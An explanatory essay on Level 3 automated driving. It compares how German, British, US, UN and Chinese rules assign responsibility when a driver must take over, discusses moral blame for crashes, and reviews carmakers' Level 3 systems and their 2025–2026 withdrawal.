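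The manufacturer decides what counts as proper use. If it designs the system for motorways only, a driver who uses it on a country road loses the right to look away. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, reports criticism that this turned carmakers into substitute legislators, but rejects it because the approval authority can restrict the use a manufacturer proposes.

German law makes the keeper of a car, usually its owner, liable for the harm it causes without proof of fault. The keeper's insurer pays, so people injured in a crash do not have to wait for a court to settle who was driving. The reform kept this rule and doubled the maximum amounts for automated driving. It also requires the car to store data on its automated driving, which would help an insurer trying to recover the money from the manufacturer. Gleiss Lutz considered the reform incomplete because it left the division of liability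 between keeper, driver and manufacturer otherwise unchanged.

### Britain: immunity until the request expires

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it while a self-driving feature is on. Under section 47, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, with some exceptions. If the car speeds or runs a red light, responsibility falls mainly on the "authorised self-driving entity", the company that obtained the car's authorisation. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

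The most important exception concerns takeover requests. According to Shoosmiths, a British law firm, the user loses immunity and becomes liable for the driving when a transition demand runs out. In section 7, the UK Parliament requires that the transition period be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, that the car keep driving safely in the meantime, and that it be able to deal safely with a user who never responds.

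The Act does not fix the length of that period. The British government asked for views on it in December 2025, in the section on users-in-charge and transition demands of the Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, one proposal was a minimum period. In June 2026 the government consulted on the safety principles that self-driving cars must meet, but its *Automated Vehicles* leaves the handover to other rules. The government aims to have the detailed legislation ready by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

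The number of seconds the government chooses will also determine when a user becomes criminally responsible. With a ten-second period, the slowest phone users in the British simulator study would have lost their immunity before they took control. Most would have committed no offence, because the car would have begun to stop safely. But if it stopped badly, they could be held responsible for a manoeuvre they had not chosen and might not have understood.

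German and British rules also differ on silent failures, such as the unannounced drift in DEKRA's experiment. A British user-in-charge would keep the immunity because no request had been issued, let alone expired. A German court would have to decide whether the drift was an obvious circumstance that the driver should have noticed, and most of DEKRA's participants did not realise that anything was wrong.

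### The United States: state law and juries

Congress has passed no law on who is liable when an automated car crashes, so liability depends on state law and on ordinary negligence and product liability law. States disagree on who the operator is. California's Vehicle Code treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator of an autonomous vehicle, while Florida's traffic law generally treats the automated driving system as the operator once it is on.

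*Self-Driving Vehicles*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the Level 3 handover as murky. If the car requests a takeover too late, or the human does not respond, both the manufacturer and the user may be sued. A jury might divide the fault between them, as the Benavides jury did between Tesla and the driver after a Level 2 crash.

Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The firm's examples involve cars with nobody at the wheel. It is less clear what an officer would do about a Level 3 car whose user was in the driver's seat reading a newspaper.

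A federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that a vehicle is safe. It passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11. Greenberg Traurig points out that it would not create liability rules or protect a compliant manufacturer from lawsuits.

| | System on, no request | During the request | Request expired, no response | After the human takes control |
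|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | User is the driver but may look away | User must take over without culpable delay | User probably at fault for the delay | User |
| Britain | Authorised company | Authorised company | User | User, in general |
| United States | Depends on the state | Manufacturer, user or both | Manufacturer, user or both | Usually the user, though a jury may share the fault |

The table shows who is responsible for the driving, which may differ from who pays. In Germany the keeper's insurer compensates the victim in every column. Under a 2018 Act, insurers in Britain must likewise pay first when a car was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

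### A general UN regulation

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted general rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two versions with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle and others recognise the approval. It covers buses and lorries as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

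The UN rules for automated driving keep human fallback as an option. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by a vehicle security company, describes two classes of system, one that needs a fallback user and one that doesn't. The first class must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. Both classes must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

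Checking readiness would go further than checking that someone is awake and belted in, but much depends on how readiness is defined. An April 2026 proposal on where the user must have looked, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lists the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display as relevant zones. It says that a look at one of them could be enough for some systems and situations. The drivers in Gothenburg tended to look at the instrument panel first after a takeover request. If that look alone could satisfy the check, a driver might pass it by reading the takeover message.

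AAMVA (2026), the association of American licensing officials, welcomed the draft's provisions on takeover requests and misuse. It also asked for testable criteria to separate Level 3 from Level 4 and for an official record of each vehicle's level. These would help a police officer who finds someone watching a film at the wheel. But the request for testable criteria conflicts with SAE International's view that no test can establish a level. A regulator could test how well a car stops by itself, but would still have to ask the manufacturer whether the design relied on someone taking over.

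GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's own standard, GB 44721:2026, published in July 2026, will apply to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes as part of its minimal risk manoeuvre. This addresses the problem of stopping in a live lane and makes the car less dependent on its human fallback.

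### Who is to blame after eight seconds

Suppose a woman is reading on her phone while a Level 3 car drives her along a motorway at 100 km/h. The car detects road works and requests a takeover. She hears the chime but wants to finish the page. Eight seconds and 222 metres later, the car is still driving itself when it hits a maintenance lorry.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for the failure of an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Her term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish drew on accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors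 over the design of the control room.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had worried about the reverse in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that there might be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. When a machine learns from data, its makers may be unable to foresee its behaviour and its user may be unable to control it.

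The woman with the phone had some control, because she heard the request and could have responded but chose to read on. In the Gothenburg road trials every driver switched off the automation within ten seconds, so responding did not take superhuman ability. Criticising her for the delay is reasonable, but the crash occurred while the car still had to drive safely, which included avoiding a lorry ahead. If a court blamed her alone, she would be a moral crumple zone for the car's failure to stop.

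British law would prevent this if the demand had not expired at eight seconds. German law makes it more possible, because she was legally the driver and a court could find her delay culpable. The court would still have to connect the delay to the crash. If the car's records showed that it never detected the lorry, the defence could argue that she was entitled to expect the car to brake.

Elish's warning applies more strongly to a user who does what the car asks. Suppose the woman drops the phone at once, takes the wheel after two seconds, steers away from the road works and hits a car in the next lane that she did not see. In all three legal systems she is now the driver, or probably is. A person who responds promptly can therefore be worse off in law than one who sits still, even though she was following instructions and nobody could have learned the positions of the surrounding cars in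 two seconds. In the laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people needed at least seven seconds to learn them.

The responsibility gap is harder to find here, because somebody is legally liable in each country, even if only an insurer. Moral blame is less certain. If the software misread the lorry because of an unusual pattern of reflective stripes that no engineer could have predicted, perhaps no individual deserves blame for the error. But the company knew that such errors would happen, decided how many to accept and sold the car anyway. It can be responsible for that decision without having foreseen this particular error.

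Legislators can close a responsibility gap by assigning responsibility to someone, and the person in the driver's seat is the easiest choice, but this is also how a moral crumple zone forms. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in 2015 that it would be unfair to hold users responsible for failing to intervene if they had no real chance to do so. They suggested that users could instead share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. The British Act comes closer to this than the German one while the machine is driving, but neither gives much protection to someone who has just taken over in good faith.

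### Early attempts: Google and Audi

Google tried human fallback before any carmaker sold it. In 2012 it lent automated cars to employees for their motorway commutes, after they promised to watch the road at all times. According to the project's monthly report for October 2015, one employee turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone while the car was travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h). John Krafcik, who later ran the company's self-driving business, Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that people had also napped and put on make-up during the tests. He said it was hard for them to take over because they had lost awareness of the context. The company decided to build cars that would never need a driver to take over.

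This is the clearest case of a company abandoning human fallback because of how people behaved, but the evidence is limited. Google published anecdotes instead of rates, and its employees had a duty to supervise, so the trial resembled Level 2. The man looking for his laptop would have broken his promise to Google, but in a Level 3 car he might only have needed to stay in his seat. Krafcik's point about lost context does apply to Level 3, and later experiments support it.

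In 2017 Audi presented the A8 with the hardware for a Level 3 feature, meant for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but it never switched the feature on for customers. In April 2020 the company confirmed that the feature would not arrive in that generation of the car. There was still no international regulation under which to approve it, and the model was well into its production life. The UN forum adopted one, Regulation 157, two months later. By April 2021, according to the German government, no manufacturer had applied for approval of a Level 3 car in Germany, although the law had let drivers there look away from the road for almost four years.

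### Three systems that reached customers

Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW did bring Level 3 to the road. The table is based mainly on the comparison by Hua and colleagues.

| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | Japan, 2021 | Germany, 2022; California and Nevada, from 2023 | Germany, 2024 |
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 60 km/h in Germany (95 km/h from 2025); 64 km/h in the US | 60 km/h |
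| Roads | Divided highways | Mapped, divided highways | Mapped, divided highways |
| Time to take over | Not published; estimated at 5 to 10 s | 10 s | Not published; probably 10 s |
| If nobody responds | Stops, moving to the outer lane or shoulder where there is one | Stops in its lane and calls for help | Stops in its lane |

Honda's system is the oldest and has the most capable stop. Hua and colleagues report that it can change lanes to reach the shoulder, whereas the two German systems cannot. The German systems would apparently fall short of the new Chinese standard. Stopping in the lane is easier to justify in a traffic jam than at 95 km/h, the speed Mercedes-Benz later offered in Germany.

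Honda's system was the most limited. It switched on in heavy congestion, often below 30 km/h, and could hand back control once traffic reached about 50 km/h. Honda built only 100 of the cars and offered them only for lease. Mercedes-Benz gives the driver a stronger prompt than a sound and a message by lighting the steering wheel red and tightening the seat belt.

None of these systems worked at full motorway speed, so no private buyer has had to take over from one at 130 km/h.

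### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready and would work at up to 60 km/h. In August, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the system because of its cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. Stellantis told Reuters that there was "limited market demand" and that the technology remained available.

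In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. German press reports attributed this to low demand and high production costs, and the company said it was still working on a more capable version. BMW then dropped Level 3 from its revised 7 Series. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW cited weak demand and is continuing development.

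The systems' limits make low demand plausible. Mercedes-Benz charged American customers about $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot. A commuter who spent 20 minutes in suitable traffic every working day, 230 days a year, would use it for about 77 hours and pay roughly $33 an hour. Someone who drove in such traffic once a week would pay about five times as much per hour. Rain, darkness or an unmapped road could reduce the hours further.

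Cost, demand and the narrow operational design domain are therefore closely linked. A Level 3 car needs backup steering and braking and extra sensors even if it drives itself only in traffic jams, so the buyer gets little for the added equipment. Customers would have more reason to pay for a system with a wider domain, but human fallback looks less safe there because traffic would be faster and drivers would be inattentive for longer.

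Lawyers cite liability as a reason for carmakers' retreat from Level 3 more than carmakers do. Greenberg Traurig writes that some carmakers have retreated "precisely because of this liability risk", but it does not name them. The firm advises companies on liability and may overstate its role. Carmakers, however, have good reason not to say publicly that they fear lawsuits over cars still on the road.

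### New plans, and permits in China

Other companies are moving towards Level 3. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. It cited the hundreds of millions of miles customers had driven with Super Cruise, its Level 2 system. That experience should help with maps and software, but it is much weaker evidence of how well people can take over after watching a film.

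Ford said in January 2026 that it too would have an eyes-off system in 2028, on a new family of cheaper electric cars. This reversed its 2016 plan to skip Level 3 and go directly to driverless cars. Volkswagen plans to introduce Level 3 in China in 2027.

China has proceeded in stages. Hua and colleagues report that by 2024 nine brands, including BYD, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, had announced permits to test Level 3 cars on Chinese roads. In December 2025 the government approved two models, from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for use on designated roads. Changan's car may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Fleet companies linked to the manufacturers operate the cars, so these permits did not make them available to ordinary buyers. The fleets could still produce useful data because their operators can record every takeover,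 although trained employees do not represent tired commuters well.

The American plans are weaker evidence than products would be, since Audi had a finished car and Stellantis a system that it called ready, and neither reached a customer. The plans still suggest that the industry has not concluded that human fallback cannot work, because at least two large manufacturers, with years of data on how their customers use Level 2, are prepared to spend money on it.

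### What a withdrawal can show about safety

Critics of Level 3 may be tempted to treat the retreat as an admission that the handover is unsafe. How much it supports them depends on whether carmakers would have withdrawn anyway. Let W stand for a withdrawal. The odds that a system is unsafe, after news of its withdrawal, are

odds after = odds before × P(W | unsafe) / P(W | safe)

The last two terms are the probabilities that the carmaker would withdraw an unsafe system and a safe one. Suppose that hardly anybody is buying the system, so these probabilities are 95% and 80%. A withdrawal should then raise someone's estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to only 54%. If the system had been selling well, the probabilities might have been 70% and 10%, and a withdrawal should raise the same estimate from 50% to 88%. These figures are illustrative, but the actual withdrawals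 look much more like the first case.

The lack of reported American crashes involving Drive Pilot also suggests, though only weakly, that the withdrawals were not due to a failure of the human fallback. No regulator ordered these systems off the road, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz both say they are still developing Level 3, which they would have little reason to do if they were convinced that people cannot take over safely. But the companies have not published how often their customers ignored requests to take over or how many automatic stops their cars made, so the withdrawals can't show that the human fallback works either.

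Human factors may also have affected the decisions indirectly. Carmakers and regulators may have kept the first systems slow partly because a slow car is safer to hand over and to stop, and the low speed then limited what customers would pay. If so, the difficulty of relying on a human driver contributed to the commercial failure without causing any crashes. The companies have not publicly confirmed this, and the cost of sensors could explain the same caution.

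Carmakers that move away from Level 3 still rely on the human driver. Mercedes-Benz has turned to an advanced Level 2 system that steers through city traffic while the driver supervises. The United Nations states in its rules for such systems that there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". The manufacturer thus avoids the legal difficulty of the handover, but the driver has to watch a system that seldom needs help. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, warns in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that a driver who is not fully focused lacks the awareness needed to prevent a crash. It also complains that the European Union has no central agency to monitor crashes involving these systems. If customers move from Level 3 in traffic jams to Level 2 on every road, carmakers will depend more on human fallback.
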